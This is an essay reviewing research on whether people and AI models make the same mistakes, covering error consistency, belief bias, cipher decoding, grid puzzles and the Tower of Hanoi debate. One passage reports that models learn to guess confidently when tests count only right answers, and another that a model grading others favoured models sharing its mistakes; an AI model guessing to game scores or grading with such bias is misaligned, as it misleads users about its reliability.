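On the coloured-grid puzzles, people were right 73.0% of the time and o3 77.1%. Those percentages don't show whether people and o3 failed on the same puzzles. o3 might fail mostly on puzzles that people also find hard, or on ones that nearly everybody solves, and a user trying to predict where it will fail needs to know which.

### Measuring shared mistakes

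Two learners who each get 80 of the same 100 questions right may have missed the same 20 questions, or they may have no mistake in common. Counting how often they agree isn't enough to show whether their mistakes are related, because two learners who are usually right will mostly be right together by chance. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) therefore subtracts the agreement that chance would produce.

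They count an agreement whenever both learners are right or both are wrong. If the accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the mistakes are unrelated, the expected agreement is

*E* = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

For two learners at 80%, this is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Agreement can exceed that by at most 1 − *E*, so error consistency is the part of this possible excess that the learners actually show. With *O* for the observed agreement,

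κ = (*O* − *E*) / (1 − *E*)

If the two learners agree on 84 of the 100 questions, κ is (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5. If they agree on 68, it is 0.

| Questions that both miss | Observed agreement | κ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 100% | 1 |
| 12 | 84% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 68% | 0 |
| 0 | 60% | −0.25 |

Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, interpret κ as the share of results one learner copies from another. In their model, the learner copies the other's result on some questions, right or wrong, and answers the rest independently with the same accuracy. If it copies half the results, the two agree on all of those and, by chance, on 68% of the rest, so their total agreement is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.84.

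This reading doesn't hold when the accuracies differ. A learner at 90% and a learner at 60% must disagree on at least 30 questions in 100, so κ can't rise above (0.70 − 0.58) / 0.42, or about 0.29, even if the weaker learner misses every question the stronger one misses. If one learner makes no mistakes, κ is 0 whatever the other does. The measure also ignores which wrong answer each learner gave, so a person who calls a cat a dog and a network that calls it a car count as agreeing.

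### People and networks looking at the same pictures

The first results showed networks agreeing closely with one another and hardly at all with people. Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with sixteen convolutional networks, and with CORnet-S, a network modelled on the visual system of primates. On 1,280 images that combined the outline of one thing with the surface of another, the average values were these:

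| Pair | κ |
| --- | --- |
| Two people | 0.331 |
| ResNet-50 and a person | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S and a person | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

CORnet-S had the best score at the time on a benchmark that measures how brain-like a network is, but it made nearly the same mistakes as an ordinary network.

The correct answer for each of these images is the object its outline shows, so the networks' reliance on texture explains part of their low agreement with people. But agreement was also close to zero on line drawings, which have no misleading texture. Agreement was higher on silhouettes, where the more accurate networks' errors were also more like people's.

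A year later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) reported a larger comparison in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*. They tested 52 networks on 17 sets of altered pictures, such as sketches, blurred photographs and photographs with added noise. Between four and ten people classified each set, seeing each picture for a fifth of a second. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, came closest to people, with an average κ of 0.281, compared with 0.208 for an ordinary ResNet-50. Noisy Student, the most accurate network, had only 0.169, but its accuracy was so far above the human level that the limit on κ may explain some of the low score.

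The average also obscures a difference between the sets. More accurate networks made more human-like errors on five of them (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, blurred pictures and the outline-and-surface images), but not on the other twelve.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks make the same mistakes as one another because they learn the same shortcuts from the same photographs. If so, training data should matter more than design. A network too limited to learn the usual shortcuts should also err differently. They tested both predictions by comparing an ordinary ResNet-50 with four other networks:

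| Compared with ResNet-50 | Sketches | Restyled photographs | Line drawings | Silhouettes | Outline and surface |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 (another design, same training photographs) | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50 trained on restyled photographs | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| A vision transformer (a very flexible design) | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
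| BagNet-9 (sees only tiny patches) | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

A network of a different design made more similar mistakes than a network of the same design with different training. The difference was small on silhouettes, and BagNet-9 nearly matched the transformer on the outline-and-surface images, so the explanation is plausible but incomplete.

All of these values are noisy. Klein and colleagues calculated that with 400 pictures the 95% interval around κ is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and networks. When they reanalysed the 2021 data, people still agreed with one another more than any network agreed with them. But each network's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking, so the data don't support most claims that one network errs more like people than another. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per learner and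 accuracies of around 75%.

Models trained on much larger collections from the web have moved closer to people but have not generally caught up. *LAION-C* (2025), a set of distorted images designed to be hard for such models, gave values between 0.15 and 0.45. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) compared which questions were difficult for people and for models on six tests of reading charts and graphs. Every model agreed with people far less than the variability in the human data would have allowed.

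In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) found the first clear exceptions. They gave 45 vision models 80 silhouettes to sort into 16 categories and compared the results with published answers from ten people. Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the people. Four of these agreed with people's errors at least as well as people agreed with one another, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest agreement. The median κ for the other 30 was 78% of the κ between people.

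Eighty pictures is far fewer than Klein and colleagues recommend, so luck partly determined which four models reached the human level. Silhouettes were also an easy test of similarity, because they were among the pictures on which networks' errors were already most like people's in 2020 and 2021. The result shows that, on silhouettes, a model can be more accurate than people and still match a person's errors about as well as another person does. It is little evidence about noisy or rotated pictures, where greater accuracy had not made networks' errors more like people's.

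### Language models that share mistakes

Language models also tend to make the same errors, possibly because they are trained on similar data. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in 2025. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. They would do so a third of the time if each picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors, but large, accurate models shared many errors even when their companies and designs differed.

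Shashwat Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion that year, using a version of error consistency that accounts for which answer each model gives. More capable models made more similar mistakes. When one model graded the answers of others, it also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to its own.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions rather than the models. A question can have a wrong option that would tempt people too, or the answer key may be wrong, in which case the best models will all be marked wrong for giving the correct answer. Neither study gave the questions to people, so neither can show how much of the agreement is specific to models.

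If three models are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. If they all miss the same questions, the vote is no more accurate than a single model.

However, different models don't share all their errors. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) asked models that take both pictures and text to click on objects in an image. When the same model tried again, it repeated 64% to 83% of its errors. A second model only partly shared the tendency to make those errors, so it was better at revealing mistakes than a second attempt by the first model.

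### Belief bias

The best-known mistake that people and language models have in common concerns arguments with believable or unbelievable conclusions. Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard used this one in 1983:

- No nutritional things are inexpensive.
- Some vitamin tablets are inexpensive.
- Therefore, some vitamin tablets are not nutritional.

One argument has the premises that no nutritional things are inexpensive and that some vitamin tablets are inexpensive, and it concludes that some vitamin tablets are not nutritional. The argument is valid, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the premises are, because an inexpensive tablet that was nutritional would contradict the first premise. The conclusion conflicts with what many people think, which is that vitamin tablets are nutritional.

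Now compare an argument with a believable conclusion:

- No addictive things are inexpensive.
- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
- Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The conclusion is obviously true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. If expensive cigarettes were addictive, cheap ones weren't, and nothing else was, both premises would hold, but the conclusion would be false because every addictive thing would be a cigarette.

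Evans and colleagues asked people to judge only whether the conclusion followed. Across their experiments, people accepted these shares of the arguments:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

People did respond to logic, since they accepted more valid arguments than invalid ones whether or not the conclusion was believable. But they also showed belief bias, accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones.

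In daily life, the believability of a conclusion is a reasonable proxy for the quality of the argument. A valid argument with true premises can't have a false conclusion, so a listener who knows the conclusion is false also knows that the argument is invalid or has a false premise. The experiment makes this proxy unreliable by asking people to assume the premises are true, which many of them fail to do.

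Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues compared people and language models on new arguments of this kind in 2024. Both were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one. People also tended to take longer on problems where the models' confidence was lower.

The comparison also included the Wason selection task, in which a person sees four cards and a rule such as "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other", and must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule. The right choices are the D and any card showing a number other than 3. People and models were less alike on this task. People did much worse than the large models and made different mistakes.

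People and models both show belief bias, and their errors are similar in direction and partly in detail, but the similarity doesn't extend to reasoning in general. The bias may also have different causes in people and models. A model learns from text written largely by people, who tend to argue for conclusions they believe, so it could learn to associate "therefore" with believable statements without going through whatever a person goes through when a conclusion seems absurd.

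### When a model can work through the argument

Those models mostly had to answer immediately. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps first, so it can replace "vitamin tablets" and "nutrition" with letters and check the form of the argument without belief interfering. Evans and Jodie Curtis-Holmes found in 2005 that people also show more belief bias when they have to answer quickly.

Tiwalayo Eisape and colleagues found in 2024 that larger versions of Google's PaLM 2 were more logical than smaller ones, and more logical than people. Even the largest made systematic mistakes, some of them similar to people's. For example, the order in which an argument mentioned its terms affected its answers. In 2025, Aheli Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on syllogisms, the kind of two-premise argument used above. Some judged the logic perfectly or almost perfectly, and others did not.

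Belief bias is therefore not a fixed property of language models, and it has become a poor basis for comparing the strongest ones with people. A model that judges every syllogism correctly has no belief bias on that test, and its error consistency with people is 0 because it makes no errors. This doesn't mean that the model reasons differently from a careful person. Testing that would require harder arguments, on which both still make mistakes.

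### Answers that look like ordinary text

Thomas McCoy and colleagues argued in 2023 that a language model's accuracy depends on how probable the right answer is as a piece of text, even on tasks with exact answers, where that probability shouldn't matter.

In a cipher that moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, "Gur png fng" decodes to "The cat sat". With one letter changed, "Gur pnc fng" decodes to "The cap sat". The second sentence is no harder to decode letter by letter, but a model biased toward ordinary sentences may still write "cat".

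Suppose a model extracts only uncertain information from the coded letters, and this information favours "cap" over "cat" by two to one. If "cat" is 50 times as common as "cap" in such a sentence, the combined odds are 25 to 1 for "cat". Combining evidence and expectation this way is sensible for reading bad handwriting, but a solver who applies a cipher exactly doesn't need the expectation, because the cipher determines every letter.

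McCoy and colleagues found that GPT-4 decoded simple ciphers correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, compared with 13% when it was unlikely. It also did better when letters were shifted by 13 places, which is common on the internet, than with rarer shifts. OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which they tested in 2024, did much better overall but was still less accurate when the answer was unlikely. On one cipher task, its accuracy ranged from 92% on the most probable answers to 47% on the least probable.

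Few people seem likely to make this mistake, since someone with a pencil and an alphabet can decode "cap" as easily as "cat". But people do rely on expectation when they read, which is why proofreaders miss errors in familiar words, and a tired person decoding the fortieth sentence might start to guess. Without people's scores on the same ciphers, the comparison shows where models are weak but not how much people differ from them. A model that can run a short program avoids the problem, because the program applies the shift whether or not the result makes sense.

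### Different mistakes on the same puzzle

Mistakes can also be informative, because a wrong answer may be nearly right or may follow a completely different rule. *Do Large Language Models Solve ARC Visual Analogies Like People Do?* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues, 2024) compared people's and models' mistakes on puzzles made of small coloured grids, like those in ConceptARC, but each puzzle gave only one example of the change. Visitors to an Amsterdam science museum, aged 3 to 76, did the puzzles on tablets, while language models received them as tables of digits.

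There were eight simple puzzles and eight harder ones. These are the average scores:

| | Ages 3–5 | Ages 6–8 | Ages 9–11 | Ages 12 and over | Models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple puzzles | 17.2% | 49.8% | 73.9% | 80.4% | 33.2% |
| Harder puzzles | – | 56.2% | 74.0% | 64.8% | 11.9% |

Two raters, who didn't know whether an answer came from a person or a model, sorted the wrong ones into types:

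- A copy error repeats one of the given grids, exactly or nearly.
- A concept error makes the right kind of change but gets a detail wrong, such as the colour.
- A matrix error combines the given grids cell by cell, for example by laying all three on top of one another.
- Anything else counts as "other".

Young children and models both made many copy errors, and children largely stopped making them as they got older. People made more concept errors than models did, and models made more matrix errors. In one case models seemed to have done arithmetic with the numbers that stood for the colours. Purple was 6 and teal was 4, and the answer contained orange, which was 2.

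Two of the harder puzzles had two acceptable solutions, one based on the idea of inside and outside and the other on deleting certain rows or columns. People used the inside-outside solution in 115 of their 141 correct answers, and models used it in one of their seven. Seven answers are too few to say much about models, but the result is consistent with the others.

The raters initially agreed on only 75% of the answers, the museum was noisy, and parents sometimes helped. More seriously, people saw colours while models were given digits, as on ConceptARC. Most of the models were open ones that were weak even in early 2024, and the GPT models, which were among the best, rarely copied. Newer models solve nearly all of the much harder ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, so the mixture of errors describes an early generation of language models rather than the current one.

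Children and models may also copy for different reasons. Psychologists regard copying as a stage children pass through before they can work out how two grids are related. A language model has learned from text that often repeats itself, so repeating part of the input may be a likely continuation.

### What comes to mind for "art"

Many of the differences so far come from older or weaker models. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) found a difference that persists in much newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They repeated an experiment in which people read abstract nouns and wrote down what came to mind. For "art", a person might mention a painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe.

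The researchers gave 293 such nouns to 21 models, ten times each, and had another model sort the responses into four categories: the senses and movement, emotions and other inner states, social life, and associations between words. For each noun, they compared the models' mix of categories with people's. The best model's correlation with people averaged 0.37, compared with an estimated correlation of about 0.97 between two groups of people. Models gave more word associations than people did and fewer responses about emotions. Sorting three leading models' responses by hand hardly changed the correlations.

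In a second experiment, with 236 other abstract words and different categories, the figures were 0.33 for the best models and 0.91 for people. Larger models weren't reliably closer to people in the first experiment.

The comparison somewhat favors people. Two large groups agree closely because individual quirks average out, but one model answering ten times is more like one person answering ten times, and a single person would also fall short of 0.97. This can't fully explain the gap, because the models agreed with one another more than with people, whereas an idiosyncratic individual should resemble the human average more than it resembles other individuals. The models seem to share habits that people don't have.

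None of these responses is a mistake, because there is no correct response to the word "art". The study is relevant because it shows models diverging from people together, as they do on many pictures. The difference between models and people was much smaller when Chlapanis and colleagues asked models to rate how strongly 751 nouns related to things like emotion, colour or time. The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's, against 0.89 between people, and larger models did better. So a model may rate a word as related to emotion when asked, yet not mention emotion unprompted. The result of comparing people and models can therefore depend heavily on whether the question supplies the categories.

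### Guessing the next answer from the last one

People infer what a model can do from a few of its answers, as they do with other people. Someone who solves a hard calculus problem can presumably add two fractions. This works for people because their abilities go together in familiar ways. Because people make the same inference about models, they find a potemkin surprising.

In 2024, Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan told people that a person or a language model had answered one question correctly or incorrectly, and asked whether the same person or model would get another question right. They collected nearly 19,000 judgments, using questions from 79 tasks. The judgments were systematic enough that a small language model could predict many of them from the wording of the two questions.

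They then checked how well models did on the questions people would choose to trust them with. When mistakes had serious consequences, larger models, including GPT-4, could do worse on those questions than smaller ones. The larger models gave more right answers overall, but some of those right answers led people to trust them with other questions that they got wrong.

Suppose people would trust either of two models with the same 50 questions out of 100. The first model gets 90 of the 100 right, but all ten of its mistakes are among the trusted 50, so it is right on 80% of the questions people give it. The second gets only 80 right, but all its mistakes are among the other 50, so it is right on every question people give it. The second model is therefore safer to use despite being less accurate overall, at least until people start trusting it with more questions.

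Vafa and colleagues tested models that are now old, and people's expectations of models have probably changed with use. But greater accuracy won't necessarily remove the problem, because when a model makes fewer mistakes, users have fewer chances to learn where it makes them.

### Do a model's errors cluster?

These expectations may fail because there is no pattern to learn. Bruce Schneier, a computer security specialist, and Nathan Sanders argue in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025) that people's errors cluster at the limits of their knowledge, while a language model's errors come "at seemingly random times, without any clustering around particular topics". They also say a person who is bad at calculus will often say "I don't know", but a model's answers are as confident when they are wrong as when they are right. The essay gives examples but no measurements.

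The claim about topics, taken literally, was already wrong when they made it. When Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 on 57 subjects in 2020, it scored 69% on American foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, where guessing would give 25%. Errors also cluster by type of task. On ConceptARC, o3 was much better at counting than at removing stray marks.

There is also evidence that errors don't occur at random. *From Seeing to Reporting* tested whether each object in an image had the same chance of being reported, and rejected this hypothesis for all 12 combinations of model and data. Some objects were much easier to miss than others, and a model that made a mistake once usually made it again. This evidence is about images, so it doesn't show that errors cluster by topic.

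Schneier and Sanders's claim is easier to defend if it means that errors don't cluster where people would look for them. A misleading keyword, an improbable answer or an irrelevant clause can make a model fail in any subject. A user who sorts questions into history, chemistry and arithmetic will therefore see mistakes scattered across all three, but sorting the same questions by the probability of the answer might show a clear pattern. This would also fit Vafa and colleagues' finding, since people judged the models by the kinds of similarity that work for judging other people.

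The claim about confidence depends on the model. In 2025, OpenAI published results for two of its small reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The older model, o4-mini, fits the description well, as it almost never declined to answer and was usually wrong. The newer one got about as few questions right but declined to answer more than half of them. Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI argue that models learn to guess because tests count only right answers. On such a test o4-mini scores two points higher, so its developers would have no reason to prefer the model that declines when it is unsure.

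## What "people do it too" can and cannot prove

Pupils also guess in exams when a blank earns nothing, so o4-mini's habit of answering regardless is not peculiar to machines. Many reports of machine error meet this reply, that people do it too. Some who say it mean that the machine is better than its critics think, and others mean that people are worse. Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

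1. People make a certain error.
2. The model makes the same error.
3. The tests were comparable.
4. The error has the same cause in both.
5. So the model understands as people do, or people understand no more than the model.

Usually the speaker states the first two and leaves the others unsaid.

### Whose error, and which one

The claim that people make the same error is often a guess. Mirzadeh and colleagues never gave people the problem about the small kiwis, so nobody knows how many adults would subtract them. The claim also leaves open which people make the error. In Grenoble, most of the younger pupils calculated the captain's age, but most of the older ones didn't. Someone deciding whether to rely on a model is normally comparing it with a competent adult, and an error that most people outgrow is of little use in that comparison.

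The second step depends on how closely the errors match. The pupil who added sheep to goats and the model that subtracted kiwis both used an irrelevant number. But the captain problem has no answer, whereas the kiwi problem has one, and models usually solved such problems without the extra clause. The size of the effect matters too. People recognise objects faster in their expected surroundings, as Geirhos and colleagues note, but removing those surroundings harms people's judgments much less than a network's.

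### Comparable tests

For the third step, *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows methods from psychologists who study infants and animals. Infants seem to know something about gravity, because they stare longer at an object that floats than at one resting on a surface. They still drop their toys without seeming to expect them to fall, but apparently because they have poor control of their hands. Other differences remain even when a test allows for physical limits. Chimpanzees may not have the vocal tract to produce English, so researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him sign language. He learned some signs but no grammar.

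Firestone proposes three rules for comparing people with machines:

- Put human limits on the machine. Elsayed and colleagues did this when they put a model of the retina in front of the networks that their altered photographs had to fool, and the photographs misled people too.
- Put the machine's limits on people. An image classifier has to pick one of its fixed labels, while a person can say that a pattern looks like a crossword but isn't one.
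- Give each learner the version of the task that suits it.

His example for the last rule concerns small pieces of photographs. Shimon Ullman and colleagues found that people can recognise an aeroplane from a piece that shows the cockpit and a wheel, but that their accuracy drops abruptly if the piece gets slightly smaller. Networks' accuracy on the same pieces fell only gradually, so the researchers concluded that people recognise things by discrete features and networks don't. But they had picked the pieces by testing people. When Christina Funke and colleagues picked pieces by testing a network, its accuracy dropped abruptly too.

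Matching the conditions can also produce a false resemblance. Firestone supports the second rule with his and Zhou's experiment on meaningless patterns, but most of the agreement between people and machines disappeared when Dujmović and colleagues offered better alternative labels. A false resemblance is a bigger concern than a hidden similarity for the argument that people do it too, because that argument starts from a similarity.

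Firestone also describes a difference that fair testing confirmed, at least for the networks of the time. In 2018 Junkyung Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks to judge whether two shapes were the same, and all of them stayed at or near chance. On one version people needed six examples, while the best network could not reliably beat chance after a million. Both had the same two possible answers, and eyesight was not the obstacle. (Another team did find a network design that could do the task, though Firestone calls its method inefficient brute force.)

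When people and language models are tested under different conditions, the difference is often in the instructions. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a comparison by Yair Lakretz and colleagues that used sentences with nested clauses. In "The dogs that the farmer near the gates feeds bark", for example, "feeds" has to agree with "farmer" and "bark" with "dogs". People did better than the models, but they had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a prompt with a few examples, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences nested more deeply than any in the human test. The examples may have taught the models the task, but the training may also have taught it to the people, so it is hard to see why only one of the two results should count.

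Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the assumption that a failed test always shows a missing ability. A model may have the ability but fail because the test also demands something else. For example, models often do worse when asked which of two sentences is more grammatical than when researchers compare the probabilities the models give to the sentences. A model may also fail because it can't do enough computation, as when it has to answer without writing out any steps.

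A defender may always be able to find some extra demand to blame for a model's failure. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched people on analogies between strings of letters. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did much worse. Webb's team replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions, which the models did badly. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the alphabet. But this excuse can be tested by letting a model count with a short program, which should restore its performance only if it can draw analogies.

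### One error, several causes

Suppose people and a model make the same error on a fair test. The usual inference is that the model works as people do, because if it did, it would make this error. This is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. Rain makes the street wet, but a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained. Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin argued in 2023 that researchers often reason this way when they conclude that a network shares the brain's mechanism because its output matches data from brains or behaviour.

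One defence of such inferences is that scientists can hardly avoid them and don't treat them as proofs. A matching error can still make a shared cause more probable, by an amount that depends on how often the error would occur without one. Suppose a researcher starts with a 20% chance that a model and a person share a cause, and expects the model to make the error 90% of the time if they do. If models with some other cause would make it 60% of the time, seeing the error raises that chance only to 27% (0.18 out of 0.18 + 0.48). If they would make it just 5% of the time, the chance rises to 82%.

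When a proxy feature predicts the answer throughout training, many quite different learners will come to rely on it. Most shortcuts are roughly like this, so finding the same one in people and models is weaker evidence that they learn in similar ways than a shared peculiar error, or a detailed pattern of shared errors across many questions.

Even without a comparison to people, a single error can also mislead researchers about a model. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe how Tomer Ullman altered a test of whether someone can track another person's beliefs. In the original, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so expects chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, and GPT-3.5 failed to recognise that the person would now know what was in it. The error seemed to show that the model couldn't represent beliefs. But Pi and colleagues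 found in 2025 that many errors of this kind disappeared when the text stated what the change implied, such as that a person can see into a transparent bag. In those cases, the model seems not to have connected transparency with seeing.

Better evidence for a shared cause comes from changing something and checking whether both learners change with it. Researchers could do this with the kiwi problem:

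- Change the cue, by writing "a few" small kiwis instead of "five". If both learners simply use every number they find, both should stop making the error.
- Change the load, by making pupils remember a string of digits while they work. A cap on written steps would be a rough equivalent for a model.
- Change the training, by giving both a course of problems that contain spare numbers.

If all three changes affected both learners in the same direction and by similar amounts, a shared cause would be fairly likely. The results so far are mixed. People and models both show more belief bias when they have to answer immediately. But carrying a digit makes arithmetic problems harder for children and hardly affects models. When Malhotra and colleagues made shape less reliable, their network switched to the better feature, while most people kept using shape.

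### What follows from a shared cause

"The same cause" also means different things at different levels. Keller and Eisenmann use the vision scientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A pupil and a model may well resemble each other at the first level, since both learned from problems in which combining all the numbers nearly always worked. That resemblance reflects the textbooks and training sets as much as the learners, and the pupil and the model may still follow different procedures.

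Even a shared procedure wouldn't support the fifth step. A child and a program might both count the vowel letters in "smiled" and conclude that it has two syllables. But the child can also hear one beat when somebody says the word, and then work out what went wrong. We can't tell from the shared error whether the program can do that too, and the error doesn't mean that the child can't.

The two conclusions in the fifth step are also opposites, and the premises give no reason to prefer either. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) warn that people who attribute human traits to machines may go on to attribute machine traits to humans, which they call mechanomorphism. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) treats the claims that these models "think like humans" and that they have "no understanding at all" as two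 forms of the same mistake, and suggests asking which tasks a system can do reliably.

But the analogy can refute the common claim that any use of a shortcut proves a lack of understanding. Most of DeFranco and Curcio's pupils mishandled the remainder in the school problem and then ordered a sensible number of minivans. They took a shortcut even though they understood remainders, so the claim is false. One counterexample is enough to show this, so the argument doesn't require matched tests or a shared cause.

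Showing that people do it too doesn't answer narrower criticisms. Beger and colleagues say that models used unintended rules considerably more often than people did, though they don't treat such rules as incorrect. An example of a person using one doesn't refute that difference in frequency.

### Morgan's Canon and the idealised human

Researchers who agree on the evidence may still disagree about what to assume until there is more of it. In 1894, the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule, now called Morgan's canon, for favoring the explanation that requires the lower mental ability. His fox terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had seen that Tony used to put his head between the railings to look at the road, and one day happened to lift the latch. A visitor who hadn't seen Tony learn might have thought that he understood latches.

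Applied to language models, Morgan's canon means assuming pattern matching until the evidence requires something more. There is a good argument for being stricter with models than with dogs. Morgan's dog Tony had no written accounts of latches to imitate, but a model learns from text by people who understood what they were writing about, so it can produce an expert's sentences without the expert's understanding.

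The philosopher Cameron Buckner makes the opposite complaint. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he says that researchers have examined machines' scores sceptically but have hardly examined the human scores they compare them with. He uses the term "anthropofabulation" for measuring a nonhuman against an inflated idea of what people can do. Firestone agrees, and says that we tend to compare a skilled person in good conditions with a machine in bad ones. He mentions Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how closely they match human behaviour and brain activity. A small child would almost certainly score badly on the behavioural part, despite having a human brain.

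A defender of the canon can accept all this, because Buckner mainly objects to how failures are scored, and testing real people would address that objection. The canon is about how to explain successes, and a model's good answer could come from a proxy feature even if people do badly on the same question.

Buckner's side can reply that researchers apply Morgan's canon to machines and not to people. A strict reading would deny understanding to any pupil whose answers a simple rule could have produced. Teachers don't read it that strictly, because they have other evidence about pupils. In a later edition, Morgan likewise accepted the higher explanation if there was independent evidence that the animal had the higher faculty. For models, that evidence has to come from tests on shifted data or from examining the model's internals.

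The lower explanation of a network's behaviour isn't always the simpler one. If a network can add any two numbers below 1,000, the lower explanation is that it has memorised the sums, but there are a million of them, while a general method is short. Looking inside a network sometimes shows that both explanations are true. In 2022, Neel Nanda and colleagues traced how a network learned a kind of addition in which the total wraps round, as hours do on a clock. The network memorised its training examples and then developed a general method. Millière and Rathkopf point out that the memorised answers went on interfering for a while, so the network got new sums wrong although it already had a method that could solve them.

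Millière and Rathkopf also object to "mechanistic chauvinism", which is dismissing a method merely because people don't use it. They would judge a method by how generally it works. That seems right, but a rule that depends on the arbitrary digits standing for colours in a puzzle is still faulty by that standard, because it will fail when the digits change.

### Long puzzles and "The Illusion of Thinking"

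In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, set off a public argument in which "people do it too" was one of the main replies. The researchers gave reasoning models four kinds of puzzle that can be made longer without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver has to move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

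Models that write out their reasoning did better than ordinary ones on medium-sized puzzles, but both dropped to nearly zero on larger ones. Just before that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of room left. In the Tower of Hanoi with 8 disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, the models failed at about the same size. The researchers concluded that the models hadn't developed reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

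Many people objected that most of us would also fail with eight or ten disks. This is plausible, and it means that failing the long puzzle doesn't by itself show that a solver can't reason. Accuracy can fall steeply as the puzzle gets longer, even if ability stays the same. The table shows how a solver would do if it got each move right 99.73% of the time, or made about one slip in 370 moves. The last column uses an estimate of ten tokens per move (a token is a word or part of a word).

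| Disks | Moves | Chance of no slip | Tokens for the full list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 92% | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 50% | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 6% | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0.002% | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | practically none | 81,910 |

But occasional slips don't fit the results very well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with 5 disks. If that means 95%, a constant slip rate would put the first error at around move 115 in a typical failed attempt with 8 disks, not move 40. (These figures are rough, and they don't all describe the same model.)

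The comparison with people also fails at the third and fourth steps. A person normally has the pegs in view and can use an easy method. On odd-numbered moves, they shift the smallest disk one peg along, always in the same direction, which depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even. On even-numbered moves, they make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk alone. A patient person with these instructions could probably finish 255 moves, and would be more likely to fail from boredom than confusion. The models also had a method, but it didn't help them. They had no pegs to look at, but they could have written down the position after each move. At 30 tokens a position, that would take fewer than 8,000 of their 64,000 tokens. So the human and machine failures may well have different causes, but Shojaee and colleagues didn't test people, and nobody else in the dispute seems to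 have done so either.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, agreed that many people fail with eight disks, but said that we build computers to do long, tedious calculations that people get wrong. This is a fair point about what to expect from a machine, but it doesn't help us decide whether the model reasons.

The objection about output limits is separate from the comparison with people. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the models failed because the list of moves was too long to write. But by his own estimate, which the table uses, the list reaches the limit of 64,000 tokens only at 12 or 13 disks, and he concedes that most models failed before 9. He suggests that they chose to stop early, and cites an output that breaks off "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early can't explain a wrong move at move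 40. Two later studies also count against his argument. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), no answer reached the limit, so it wasn't the main cause of failure there. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting from the current position, and it still began to fail at around 8 disks.

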